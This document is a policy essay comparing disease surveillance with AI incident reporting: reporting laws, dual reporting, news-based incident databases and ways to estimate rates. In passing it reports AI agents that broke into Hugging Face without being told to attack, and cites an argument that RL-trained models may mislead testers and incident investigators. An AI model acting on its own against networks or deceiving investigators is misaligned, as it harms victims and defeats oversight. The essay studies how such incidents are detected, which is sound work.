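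In both countries, the authorities can learn of the same infection from both the doctor and the laboratory. This dual reporting helps them find omissions by either one. If a laboratory reports salmonella but no doctor does, the health department knows which doctor to contact. It can also ask whether anyone took a specimen when a doctor reports food poisoning and no laboratory result follows.

Under England's regulations, doctors and laboratories must each report a case even if the other already has. A doctor who reasonably believes that another doctor has reported the case need not report it again, and the same exemption applies between laboratories.

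Dixon, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Completeness and timeliness of notifiable disease reporting*, compared reporting by laboratories with reporting by doctors, clinics and hospitals. They took 13,269 reports on seven diseases that the health department of Marion County, Indiana, received between 2010 and 2012, and matched them to 9,034 cases. Laboratories had reported 84.4% of the cases, and doctors, clinics and hospitals had reported 19.1%. For salmonella the figures were 84.1% and 30.1%, and for hepatitis B they were 99.8% and 0.5%.

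Laboratory reports were also faster, arriving an average of 2.2 days after the test, compared with 10.5 days for reports from doctors and hospitals. Much of this advantage came from electronic reporting. Three-quarters of the cases had an electronic laboratory report, and laboratory staff had faxed a report for only 11%. Doctors' reports often contained more of what an investigator needs. They gave the patient's street address 87% of the time, compared with 75% for laboratory reports, and gave ethnicity in over half of cases, which laboratory reports almost never included.

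These percentages overstate completeness because they leave out every case that nobody reported. Epidemiologists can estimate the missing cases with a method called capture-recapture. Suppose doctors report 30 infected wedding guests, laboratories report 40, and 24 guests appear on both lists. The laboratories found 24 of the doctors' 30 cases, or 80%. If they also found 80% of all infected guests, the total is 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50. The two lists together contain 46 names, so four infected guests are on neither. In general, the estimated total is the product of the two list lengths divided by the overlap.

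The capture-recapture method assumes that being on one list does not make a case more or less likely to be on the other. This is rarely quite true. People who never see a doctor will be on neither list, so the estimate is usually too low. Durusoy and Karababa (2010), in *Completeness of hepatitis, brucellosis, syphilis, measles and HIV/AIDS surveillance in Izmir, Turkey*, used the method where the law required only clinicians to report most diseases. For the second list, they collected a year's positive results from the province's laboratories, which they matched to the official notifications.

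### How many cases the law brings in

A legal duty to report does not ensure compliance. *Completeness of notifiable infectious disease reporting in the United States* (Doyle, Glynn and Groseclose, 2002) reviewed 33 studies from 1970 to 1999 and found that reporting completeness ranged from 9% to 99%. Completeness was most strongly associated with the disease being reported. It averaged 79% for AIDS, sexually transmitted diseases and tuberculosis, and 49% for all other diseases.

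Reporting was less complete in North Carolina. Sickbert-Bennett and colleagues compared the diagnostic codes of patients at eight large health care systems with the state's records of reported cases. For 49 of 53 diseases, fewer than half of the patients appeared in the state's records. Reporting rose after the state began requiring laboratories as well as doctors to report in 1998, but the median share of cases reported across the eight systems was still only 8% in 2000–2006.

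That number is probably too low. Hospitals choose diagnostic codes partly for billing, and they coded nine patients as having smallpox, which has been eradicated. When the researchers checked medical records, only 29% of the patients coded as having tuberculosis had it. The researchers also left out HIV, syphilis, gonorrhoea and chlamydia, which belong to the group of diseases that doctors report best, according to Doyle and his co-authors. However, the codes were much more reliable for common diseases that are simple to diagnose, and reporting was far from complete even for those.

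The reporting rate was 45% for salmonella, which a laboratory can confirm from a stool sample, but only 3% for toxic shock syndrome, which requires a doctor to check for several symptoms. Sickbert-Bennett and colleagues concluded that case definitions for surveillance should be simple. If AI companies report incidents as doctors report diseases, they will report stolen model weights far more reliably than deaths to which a chatbot may have contributed.

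Both studies used data that are now more than a decade old, and electronic reporting has spread since. Pilot data from England suggested that an online form halved the time doctors took to report cases. Automation makes reporting faster and less dependent on doctors' memory, but it cannot report cases that nobody has diagnosed.

### The AI duties

Mengesha and colleagues surveyed the law in May 2026 and found AI-specific reporting duties only in the European Union, California and New York. In the EU, Article 73 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, and Article 55 covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. The California and New York laws cover only frontier developers.

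| Law | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Penalty | Publication | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems; deployers too, if they identify an incident | National market surveillance authorities | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Set by member states | No duty to publish | In practice, December 2027 or August 2028 |
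| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days for signatories of the Code of Practice | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No duty to publish | August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only | Anonymised annual summary from 2027 | January 2026 |
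| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | A new state office | 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations | No duty to publish reports | January 2027 |

The deadlines for reporting AI incidents are similar to those for disease, but they start at different moments. An English doctor's three days begin when the doctor suspects food poisoning. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, so the deadline may never begin for a company that does not look for incidents. Under Article 73, a provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. In any case, it must report within the time limits in the table, which start when it learns of the incident.

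The Code of Practice sets specific deadlines for Article 55's requirement to report without "undue delay". Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Companies that have not signed must still comply with Article 55, but these fixed deadlines do not apply to them.

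The National Law Review, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), reported that an amending law had delayed the EU's duties on high-risk systems until December 2027 for one group and August 2028 for another. Article 73 is in a different chapter of the Act from the main high-risk requirements, but it applies only to high-risk systems, so it is likely to produce few reports before those dates. The duty on general-purpose models is already in force.

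SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report, but its fines apply only to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A small company that trains a frontier model therefore has a duty to report but faces no stated fine for failing to. English doctors are in the same position, although their profession has its own disciplinary bodies.

None of these laws makes much information public. Mengesha and colleagues note that EU reports go to different authorities and that nobody has a mandate to combine or publish them. California's Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first summary until 2027, so outsiders cannot yet use one to judge whether developers are complying. The office may, but need not, pass reports to the federal government. States also notify the CDC of disease cases voluntarily, but no federal agency is responsible for collecting AI reports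 under common definitions, as the CDC is for disease reports.

The United Kingdom's health system collects notifications of diseases such as salmonella, but an official count of failures in the government's own AI systems would be harder to find. In *AI incident reporting*, a paper for the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Shaffer Shane argued that the government would learn of new AI harms from the news because it had no process for reporting them. He recommended starting with the government's own AI systems, since it could require reports from its departments without waiting for a new law.

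### Reporting one's own product

A doctor who reports a patient's salmonella infection, which probably came from food someone else cooked, loses little more than a few minutes. An AI developer reports a failure of its own product to an authority that may fine it. Relying on developers to report is like relying on the caterer in the wedding example to tell the health agency about the chicken.

Self-reporting is useful because an AI developer often holds evidence that nobody else has. It can search its logs for every conversation in which a model behaved in a certain way, whereas a doctor sees one patient at a time. But a regulator with only one source cannot tell whether a year without reports was also free of incidents. Drug manufacturers self-report too, but their regulators also hear from doctors and patients.

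Developers may not report an incident because they want to hide it or because they do not know about it. They are more likely to miss incidents after releasing a model's weights for anyone to download, because the model then runs on other people's computers and they have no logs to search. Matias and Zhang make this point in an October 2026 memo on New York's RAISE Act, and conclude that incident reporting should extend along the whole deployment supply chain, from the company that trains a model to those who build on it and run it.

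They are mainly concerned with AI agents. They write that by early 2026 people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools. Half of the downloaded agents were designed to operate in unconstrained environments, and most of those could take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer. A law that requires reports only from the few companies at the top of the chain will miss failures caused by how someone else connected the model to a bank account or a hospital's records.

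Matias and Zhang also think the RAISE Act gives some companies reasons to avoid reporting. They recommend infrastructure to make reporting easier, and strong standards for documenting and minimising conflicts of interest. The English online form is some evidence for the first recommendation, though doctors had less reason than developers to avoid filling it in. Easier reporting helps companies that are willing to report but busy, but someone else needs to be able to report the events a company would rather keep quiet about.

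### Who could be the laboratory?

A medical laboratory is a good second reporter because it routinely receives specimens, can test them, and is paid whether the result is positive or negative. No organisation in AI has all three advantages.

Deployers, the businesses and public bodies that use AI systems in their work, are the closest equivalent in existing law to a second reporter. A hospital can see that a sepsis model missed cases among its patients even if the vendor cannot. Under the EU Act, a deployer that identifies a serious incident with a high-risk system must inform the provider first and then the authorities. This is a form of dual reporting, although the amending law has delayed the rules that would make it useful. The deployer's duty does not cover general-purpose models, for which Article 55 requires only providers to report. A company that builds a customer-service agent on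 such a model has no duty under that article to report harm the agent causes.

Deployers have their own reasons not to report incidents. A hospital that reports a faulty model also reveals that it relied on one. A criminal who runs a downloaded model is its deployer, and is very unlikely to report their own misuse of it.

Cloud providers rent out the computers on which many models run. They could notice a large unauthorised transfer of data or a customer's machines attacking other networks, and there are few enough of them for a regulator to supervise. But they generally see traffic and computing use, not what a chatbot tells a teenager, and they would not see a model running on a laptop. They could therefore fill the role that laboratories play in disease reporting better for cyberattacks and stolen weights than for self-harm. Some of the largest also develop frontier models or own shares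 in companies that do, so they would need the conflict-of-interest rules that Matias and Zhang propose.

Victims can be good reporters when they are organisations with security staff. In the Hugging Face break-in, the victim disclosed the attack on 16 July 2026. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) says the company found only on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. A reporting duty that began with the developer's discovery would have required nothing of OpenAI during those four days. But victims also miss incidents, as shown by the earlier undiscovered ones that Matias and Zhang mention. Neither side had a complete list, and epidemiologists designed capture-recapture for that situation.

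Individual victims and users are in a weaker position because they cannot inspect the model or find out whether it did the same to others. They may know only that something terrible happened after a conversation with a chatbot. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to accept reports from the public, but few people will witness a "critical safety incident" as the law defines it, and the deaths that families are most likely to report generally fall outside the definition. Public health agencies usually rely on doctors rather than patients to report cases, because doctors see many patients and can recognise a pattern.

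Outside evaluators, who test models for developers or governments, come closest to having a laboratory's skills. They can try to reproduce a failure and determine whether it came from the model or from the way someone used it. However, they see models in testing more often than in daily use, and their access often depends on the developer's consent. Matias and Zhang argue that models trained by reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for reaching a goal, have an incentive to mislead testers and incident investigators, and that science has no reliable method for minimising this. Laboratories do not face this problem when they test bacteria such as salmonella. Investigators should give more weight to records that the model cannot alter, such as another company's network logs, than to the model's behaviour in a repeat test.

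A different second reporter would therefore make sense for each kind of harm. Cloud providers and hacked companies could report cyberattacks, hospitals could report failures of clinical models, and coroners could report deaths in which chatbot conversations appear in the evidence. Most of these reporters already investigate such events for other reasons, just as laboratories already test specimens for doctors. A coroner would not have to prove that the chatbot caused the death, just as a doctor in England does not have to prove food poisoning before reporting it.

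Someone would still have to match reports of the same incident. The Indiana health department had no common identifier for patients, so Dixon, Zhang and their co-authors had to link records by name, date of birth and telephone number. Matching AI reports would require at least the model's name and version and the time of the event, but a deployer may not know which version it was using. In Europe, a hospital could report a failure to its national authority while the developer of the underlying model reported the same failure to the AI Office. Neither authority has a mandate to combine the reports, so each could treat the failure as an isolated case. If the developer had not reported it, the authorities might never discover the omission from the hospital's report.

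## Informal outbreak reporting and news-based AI incident databases

People with a duty to report can miss events or keep quiet about them, so health agencies also use event-based surveillance, which draws on information that no one is required to provide. The two main AI incident databases, the AIID and the OECD's AIM, similarly draw on news about AI. Epidemiologists have used event-based surveillance since the 1990s, so there is evidence on how much warning it gives and how it fails.

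### ProMED and the automated scanners

The best-known informal system is the Program for Monitoring Emerging Diseases (ProMED), which began in 1994. The non-profit International Society for Infectious Diseases (ISID) runs it. Anyone can send ProMED a report, confidentially if they like. Its moderators are specialists in human, animal or plant disease who receive a small stipend. They check each report, drop most and publish the rest, often with a comment. One editor told American Medical News (2005) that ProMED posted perhaps 10 of every 50 reports it received.

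When ProMED's moderators hear a rumour that could matter, they may share it as a "request for information" rather than as fact, and ask thousands of doctors, vets and health officials whether they know more.

Most of ProMED's reports are media articles, according to *Landscape of international event-based biosurveillance*. Since 2007, ProMED has also worked with HealthMap to search the web for such articles automatically, a method described in *Infectious disease outbreaks among forcibly displaced persons*. A specialist still reads every item before ProMED publishes it.

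Automated scanners cover far more news than moderators can read. They collect articles, sort them by disease and place, and pass the most likely outbreak reports to human analysts or directly to a public map. *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* (Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues, 2016) describes two of these scanners. Canada's public health agency runs the Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN), which searched online news in nine languages for any kind of health hazard. Researchers at Boston Children's Hospital run HealthMap, which covered 15 languages and was largely automated.

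WHO leads a third scanner, Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), which dates from 2017 and gives analysts in many governments a shared stream of articles to search. PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas, found that 88% of the countries it had trained were using EIOS in routine surveillance within a year, but only 24% were frequent users.

### The Guangdong and Wuhan posts

ProMED owes much of its reputation to two requests for information, one about SARS and the other about COVID-19.

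On 10 February 2003, a public health consultant named Stephen Cunnion forwarded ProMED an email he had received that morning. Its writer had an acquaintance from a teachers' chat room who lived in Guangzhou, the capital of Guangdong province in southern China, and who reported that hospitals there had closed and people were dying. Cunnion had found nothing in ProMED's archives and asked whether anyone knew about the problem. ProMED published his message the same day in *Pneumonia* (2003), along with a Hong Kong government notice on "the problem of pneumonia on the Mainland", in which Hong Kong's health secretary said that his department had already contacted the Guangdong authorities.

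Officials in Guangdong knew much more than either item revealed. The next day, Guangzhou's city government held a news conference, which the Hong Kong government's *Guangzhou City Government News Conference* (2003) summarised, and China's health ministry reported the outbreak to WHO. On 12 February, WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* (2003) reported 305 cases and five deaths since 16 November. The ProMED post appeared 86 days after 16 November and one day before the official announcement. The post may have added to the pressure on the authorities, but a Hong Kong minister was already discussing the pneumonia in public, so news of it was also spreading by other routes.

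The Wuhan post also followed official action. On 29 December 2019, a hospital in the city told the local disease control centre about four pneumonia patients who all worked at the same market. The next day, the provincial health authorities informed the national centre, and the city's health commission sent hospitals an urgent notice that soon leaked online. A Chinese business reporter called the commission's hotline the following morning and confirmed that the notice was genuine.

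ProMED's *Undiagnosed pneumonia* (2019) consists of two machine-translated articles from the Chinese news site Sina, followed by a moderator's comment. Its timestamp is 23:59 on 30 December, though both articles describe events on 31 December. This is probably because midnight in Boston, where ISID has its office, is early afternoon in Wuhan. One article reported 27 cases, seven of them critical.

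The moderator had worked on ProMED's coverage of SARS and wrote that the social media activity was "very reminiscent" of the rumours at the start of that outbreak. The moderator also asked whether laboratories had tested for influenza, the SARS virus and legionella, and requested details of the patients and their contacts. A news scanner could have found the two articles, but seeing why they mattered and which facts were missing took experience.

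WHO's office in China learned of the cases on 31 December, and WHO asked the Chinese authorities for more information the next day (WHO, 2020). Like ProMED, the websites FluTrackers and Avian Flu Diary were also following reports from Wuhan (CIDRAP, *News Scan for Dec 31, 2019*, 2019).

Neither post came from a clinician who had seen a patient. Clinicians in Wuhan did detect the outbreak, but they reported it through official channels, and the news reached ProMED only because a notice leaked. ProMED contributed by spreading the news abroad quickly and asking good questions about it.

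Claims to have detected the outbreak first depend on which official date one uses. Harvard Public Health's *AI is already tracking the next pandemic* reports that BlueDot, a Canadian company that sells outbreak alerts, warned its clients five days before WHO announced that it was tracking the Wuhan cluster. But WHO's China office had known about the cluster since 31 December, and health officials in Wuhan since at least 29 December.

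### How quickly outbreaks become public

In a 2010 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Emily Chan and colleagues measured these delays for outbreaks that WHO had announced between 1996 and 2009. The median time from the start of an outbreak was 23 days to its discovery and 32 days to the first public report. Discovery got faster by 7.3% a year and public reporting by 6.2%.

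Kluberg and colleagues extended the study to 2014, covering 347 outbreaks in total. The median time to discovery fell to 20 days, but the median time to publication was still 32. Over the longer period, discovery sped up by 5.5% a year and publication by only 2.5%. Finding an outbreak depends largely on doctors and laboratories, but publishing it also depends on whether officials are willing to reveal it.

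Delays varied widely by region. In Africa, the median delay was 27 days to discovery and 43 to publication, compared with 5 and 19 in the Western Pacific, which includes China. *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags* found shorter delays in countries with more internet use and a freer press, as one would expect if much of the information travels through news sites.

*Timeliness of Nongovernmental versus Governmental Global Outbreak Communications* (Mondor, Brownstein and colleagues, 2012) analysed 266 outbreaks and found that governments were the first to make 61% of them public. Other sources were first for the remaining 39%, well below an often-quoted estimate that informal sources first identify 65% of the outbreaks WHO recognises.

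The median delay was 23 days for outbreaks that informal sources revealed and 33 days for those that governments revealed, but the difference was not statistically significant. The small sample, which Mondor and colleagues blame, is only part of the explanation, because informal sources were only about 5% faster after the team adjusted for region and for whether the outbreak came before or after SARS. Several members of the team worked for ISID, so they had no obvious reason to play down ProMED's lead.

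That study compared different outbreaks. *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks* instead matched 322 ProMED reports to WHO reports of the same outbreaks between 2003 and mid-2009. ProMED's reports came about four days earlier on average, but individual reports ranged from 54 days earlier to 37 days later.

These studies include only outbreaks that WHO eventually reported, so they can't show how many outbreaks the informal systems missed or how many false alarms they raised. Ganser, Thiébaut and Buckeridge (2022) noted in *Global Variations in Event-Based Surveillance for Disease Outbreak Detection* that nobody had systematically evaluated how well event-based surveillance detects outbreaks worldwide.

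### Three failures

In 2008 Google launched Flu Trends, which estimated US flu levels from how often people searched for certain terms. Its estimates were available a week or two before the CDC's, which were based on clinics' counts of patients with flu-like symptoms. In the winter of 2012–13, Google's estimate rose to about twice the CDC's figure. Healthy people also search for flu symptoms when influenza is in the news, and Google had changed its search engine in ways that encouraged some of those searches. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015. Researchers could detect the error by comparing Google's estimates with the clinics' figures. Most AI harms have no independent count that researchers could use to check a news-based database for similar errors.

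GPHIN failed for a different reason. Its software and analysts were still working, but the analysts had lost the authority to warn anyone outside Canada. They used to send alerts to health officials around the world. In the years before COVID-19, Canada's public health agency began to require senior managers' approval for these alerts, which stopped in 2019. When news of the Wuhan pneumonia appeared, GPHIN's staff included it in a daily report to Canadian officials but issued no international alert.

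In July 2023, *Important Updates to ProMED* (International Society for Infectious Diseases [ISID], 2023) described the service as "in dire financial straits". An appeal for $1 million in October 2022 had raised $20,000. The pandemic had greatly increased funding for disease surveillance, but funders preferred new projects to running costs, which they assumed somebody else would cover. Governments and businesses were also copying ProMED's data in breach of its terms. ISID shut down ProMED's free feeds, restricted searches of its archive and announced a paid subscription.

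The next month, 21 of ProMED's 38 paid editors and moderators went on strike, according to a press report republished by the University of Nebraska Medical Center (2023). They wanted another organization to host the service. The International Society for Infectious Diseases (ISID) admitted in its reply, *Statement on the Future of ProMED*, that it was late in paying some stipends. It had asked the heaviest users of ProMED's data for money for over a year, but none had given any.

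### Where the disease systems stand in 2026

All these systems still operate, but two of the most important are now closed to the public and a third charges for access. The table draws on a June 2026 list in *Six AI Frontiers as Global Public Good* (2026), a blog post by a staff member at Taiwan's Centers for Disease Control.

| System | Run by | Method | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProMED | ISID | Experts screen submissions and news | Paying subscribers |
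| GPHIN | Canada's public health agency | Automated news search and email alerts | Governments |
| HealthMap | Boston Children's Hospital | Automated news search and map | Anyone |
| EIOS 2.0 | WHO | Automated search, now with AI tools | Official users |
| BEACON | Boston University and HealthMap | AI agents draft reports, which editors check | Anyone |

ProMED had over 50 experts in 34 countries in January 2024, but by June 2026 its *Our Team* page listed 30 in 24 countries. EIOS has grown, and more than 110 WHO member states had used it by October 2025, when WHO launched version 2.0, according to EMPHNET's *WHO upgrades its public health intelligence system to boost global health security*.

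BEACON, the newest, dates from April 2025. Its AI agents extract the facts from a report, judge how credible and urgent they are, and write a draft for human editors to check and expand. *AI can improve disease surveillance in Europe, but human oversight remains essential* (2026), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, supports this division of labour. It describes exploratory research in which AI summarised scattered outbreak reports faster than people could.

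### How the AI databases work

Like ProMED, the AI Incident Database (AIID) relies on human editors, who decide whether each submission, usually a news article, describes an incident. They group all reports about one event under a single incident number, so an event that fifty newspapers covered still counts once. People and software then classify the incident, for instance by the type of harm.

Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database and leads the non-profit that runs it, put its total number of reports at 6,173 in a May talk, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026). By 21 September 2026, the newest incident on the database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page was number 1,697. The number of incidents may be lower, since a numbering system like this can have gaps.

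AIM is closer to HealthMap. It takes articles from a news-monitoring service whose software groups them by event. Language models then classify each event as an incident, a hazard or neither, and label it by features such as severity and industry. This process is much cheaper per article than human editing and applies the same criteria every time, but an item can be counted without anyone with relevant expertise reading it.

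The five incidents on the AIID's front page that day illustrate the biases of both databases, although five is too few to measure them:

- A former police officer in California used a network of licence-plate cameras to track a woman he was seeing and her other partners.
- A police lieutenant in Kansas used the same brand of camera to follow his estranged wife.
- A man in Florida allegedly made sexual images of a former neighbour with AI.
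- An AI note-taking tool falsely recorded that an Australian patient used psychedelic mushrooms.
- A student in Zurich reportedly used ChatGPT to plan a knife attack on three children.

Four of the five cases became news through the police, prosecutors or courts, and the fifth because the Australian patient told her story to the national broadcaster. The same tool may have put mistakes in other patients' records that nobody has noticed or thought worth a news story, and neither database would include them. The databases therefore probably over-represent criminal and shocking cases and under-represent slow or routine harms.

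Four of the five entries cite English-language sources, and three of the events took place in the United States. HealthMap has the same problem even though it searches in many languages. Its co-founder, John Brownstein, told Harvard Public Health that its tools have "a real bias in terms of geographic representation" because they depend on where media sources exist. A low count of AI incidents in a country may mean few occurred there, or that few journalists there write about AI in a language the database covers.

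Counting incidents by entry date can also make an old problem look like a new surge. The Kansas story was published in October 2022, but the AIID added it in September 2026, three days before the similar case from California. An editor who finds one case may well look for others like it. This is good practice, and epidemiologists do the same when they search old hospital records during an outbreak, but it gives old cases recent entry dates.

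The Zurich attack took place in October 2024. The article in the database, which describes ChatGPT's role, appeared almost two years later, when the attacker went on trial. Software that groups articles by date and wording could easily count the attack and the trial as two incidents. It could also merge two similar deepfake cases into one. Human editors make fewer such mistakes, but they can't read as many articles.

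News coverage may also prompt more coverage. *The Guardian* used the AIID's analysis to report that deepfake fraud had reached an "industrial scale". If such stories lead other journalists to look for deepfake fraud, their articles will enter the database and raise the count further, much as news about influenza led healthy people to search for it. Abraham and colleagues tested how well statistical methods can separate real growth in harm from changes in attention.

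### Why companies and governments do not fill the gap

McGregor meant the AIID to rely on the press only temporarily, and expected companies and governments to collect and share incidents themselves. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) concludes that after eight years this has largely not happened, and gives one explanation for companies and another for governments.

Companies understand their own failures best, but a written account of harm can be used as evidence against them. A plaintiff must show that a product harmed them, and a court can order the company to hand over its internal records. McGregor cites a March 2026 jury decision that found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits pending. Many companies still collect what he calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports, which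 contain some of the same information without using the word "harm".

Governments routinely share information about software vulnerabilities because both companies and the public benefit. Collecting reports of harm from AI is politically harder, since it could increase the liabilities of powerful companies. Public bodies also have no tradition of tracking harm from software as they might track harm from toys or ladders.

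McGregor's argument about liability is a fairly strong case against relying on companies to volunteer reports, but it is a weaker case against mandatory reporting and a weaker explanation of why governments do not require it. Drug manufacturers also face lawsuits, yet they report suspected side effects because the law requires it.

He advises companies to record incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing the companies' liability. This could make products safer, but outsiders would be unable to count the incidents, just as health authorities cannot count infections that a hospital treats but does not report.

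McGregor advises governments to begin with AI security incidents and label them as such, because institutions for sharing security data already exist. He also welcomes H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026 that would define kinds of incident and prepare for federal reporting. A security-first approach would exclude many of the harms that people most want to track, including suicides linked to chatbots. The break-in at Hugging Face doesn't fit well either, because in his May talk McGregor defined security incidents as those in which an AI system is the target, and in this case AI agents were the attackers. Nobody had told them to attack, so the event looks more like an accident, which is the category he considers politically difficult.

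### Who could be AI's reporting clinician?

News-based AI databases learn of incidents after the press does. ProMED is not entirely different, since the Guangdong and Wuhan posts and its large share of media articles show that it does not always hear from professionals before the press does. But in Wuhan the chain of reports began with doctors, who had seen several patients with the same unusual pneumonia and knew whom to tell. Journalists then picked up the official response. In the Zurich case, the chain began with a crime, and ChatGPT's part in it came up in the indictment.

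When an AI system attacks a computer network, security staff, like clinicians, know what is normal and can report something odd without knowing its cause. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack on Hugging Face to 11–13 July 2026. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in on 16 July, within five days of its start, compared with a median of 32 days for disease outbreaks. This case shows that a victim can report an AI incident promptly without waiting for anyone to establish the cause, although one well-defended company's experience is weak evidence about the average victim.

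Hugging Face could describe only what had happened on its own systems. A moderator with the right expertise could have published the disclosure with a request for information, as ProMED did for Wuhan, and asked other companies to check their logs for similar activity. This might have revealed the similar incidents at other firms sooner, although companies could also have ignored the request.

Firms that investigate cyberattacks for many clients would resemble clinicians even more, because they could recognise the same behaviour by AI agents in two unrelated networks. Their contracts usually require confidentiality, so they would need a way to report the pattern without naming the client, as doctors do when they report a case without naming the patient.

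Clinicians may be able to report psychological harm from AI much as they report disease outbreaks. A psychiatrist who admits three patients in a month with delusions that developed during long chatbot conversations is well placed to suspect a connection, even if none of the cases reaches the news. The AIID would accept a submission from the psychiatrist, but it builds its entries mostly from published documents, which would not include this observation. ProMED was designed to take such a report directly, have a specialist assess it, and ask other doctors whether they had seen similar cases.

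An AI service of this kind would need paid moderators who understand both the technology and the type of harm. The AIID already asks its readers for donations, as ProMED did before it began charging its own.

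## Turning incident counts into rates

Better reporters would make counts of AI incidents more complete, but even a complete count does not measure risk. The number of reports is the product of three quantities:

reports = exposure × harm per exposure × probability that someone reports the harm

Exposure is the number of opportunities for harm, such as miles driven or conversations held. Suppose that in an AI system's second year, people use it twice as much, its developer halves the rate of harm per use, and press interest doubles the chance that someone reports a given harm. The number of reports would double even though the rate of harm had halved.

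| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 10 million | 20 million |
| Harms per million uses | 20 | 10 |
| Total harms | 200 | 200 |
| Share reported | 10% | 20% |
| Reports | 20 | 40 |

Reports have doubled, although the total harm is the same and each use is half as risky. Someone who saw only the bottom row could not tell this apart from a year in which the system became twice as dangerous.

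The US road safety regulator requires companies to report certain crashes involving self-driving cars. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 relevant reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. They estimate that the cars drove 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so reported crashes fell from about 9.4 to about 5.4 per million miles.

The mileage in this calculation is less reliable than the crash count. For 2025, the researchers estimated the industry's total by dividing the published mileage of Waymo, the largest operator, by its estimated share of the industry. They averaged two estimates of that share, 49% of miles and 68% of crash reports, but the second reflects mileage only if Waymo's cars crash as often per mile as everyone else's. Using either share alone would still put the 2025 rate below the 2024 rate, at roughly 7.5 or 4.4 crashes per million miles, so the finding that the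 rate fell is fairly secure.

### Choosing a denominator

Self-driving cars are unusual because their exposure has an obvious unit. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, calls the lack of exposure data elsewhere the most important unsolved measurement problem in AI governance. He advises the project that produced the two database papers, so he is not a neutral judge of the problem's importance, but his examples are persuasive. Almost every Fortune 500 company uses software to track job applicants, yet nobody knows how many hiring decisions AI has shaped, because employers do not have to disclose when they use it and vendors do not report how many candidates it screens.

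A hospital could calculate the rate of injuries involving an AI system per output the system produces, per recommendation clinicians respond to, or per patient visit during which it is running. Suppose the system contributes to 10 injuries in a year in which it produces a million outputs, clinicians respond to 20,000 of its recommendations, and it runs during 5,000 visits. The rate is 1 injury per 100,000 outputs, 50 per 100,000 recommendations, or 200 per 100,000 visits. The vendor could halve the first rate without preventing any injuries by making the software update its risk scores twice as often.

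The recommendation is probably the best of the three units because it is where AI affects care. Santoro notes that most electronic health records do not mark which decisions involved an AI recommendation, though better logging could fix that. He also wants separate rates by race, gender, insurance status and type of care, since an average can hide a high rate in one group. To show that the AI system caused the injuries, the hospital would have to compare its patients with similar patients whose clinicians worked without it, because even a well-measured rate would not establish the cause.

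### Correcting for under-reporting and delay

Epidemiologists estimate unreported infections from the share of cases that get through each step between infection and report. Suppose 20% of people infected with salmonella see a doctor, 25% of those patients give a specimen, and the laboratory test detects 70% of infections. Laboratories then confirm 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.70, or 3.5%, of infections, so each confirmed case represents about 29 infections. These shares are invented, but in 2011 CDC researchers used surveys of the public and of laboratories to estimate that about 29 people in the United States were infected with salmonella for every laboratory-confirmed case.

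Few such multipliers exist for harm involving AI. Mengesha and colleagues take one from fraud research, which found that 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or to the Better Business Bureau, a consumer organisation. That implies about 20 victims per complaint. The FBI received about 42,000 complaints in 2024 and 62,000 in 2025 about a type of cryptocurrency scam that it associates with AI-generated media. At that ratio, there would have been about 850,000 victims in 2024 and 1.24 million in 2025.

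The surveys behind the 4.8% date from 2005 to 2017, and nobody knows how many of these scams involved a deepfake. A fixed multiplier also corrects only the scale of a harm, not its trend, so multiplying both years' counts by 20 leaves the growth between them at nearly 50%. Researchers would have to repeat the surveys to find out whether the growth only reflected victims becoming more willing to complain.

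Reporting delays cause a different error by making recent months look quieter than they were until the last reports arrive. Epidemiologists correct for this with a nowcast, an estimate of the present based on how late reports have been in the past. Suppose a database usually receives half of a month's incidents by the end of that month, 80% a month later and 95% a month after that. At the end of September it holds 38 incidents from July, 32 from August and 20 from September. Dividing each count by the share usually received by then gives 40 for every month (38 ÷ 0.95, 32 ÷ 0.80 and 20 ÷ 0.50), so the best estimate is that the number of incidents has not changed, even though the raw counts fell by almost half.

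The September estimate is the least reliable, since each extra report adds two incidents to it. It will also be too high if journalists have started to cover incidents sooner. McGregor called for nowcasts of AI incidents in his May talk, and Abraham and colleagues have tried one for deepfakes. Of the deepfake incidents since 2021 in the AIID, 97.7% were reported within four months. They scaled up the counts for recent months to allow for incidents not yet reported, multiplying the latest month's count by as much as five, so a single news story could become five incidents. A nowcast also doesn't correct for incidents that are never reported.

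### A six-phase test on self-driving cars

Abraham and colleagues wanted to know whether an analyst could work out the state of an AI harm from press reports alone. They assigned each month to a phase by comparing its incident count with the long-run average and looking at the three-month trend.

| Phase | Level of incidents | Trend |
|---|---|---|
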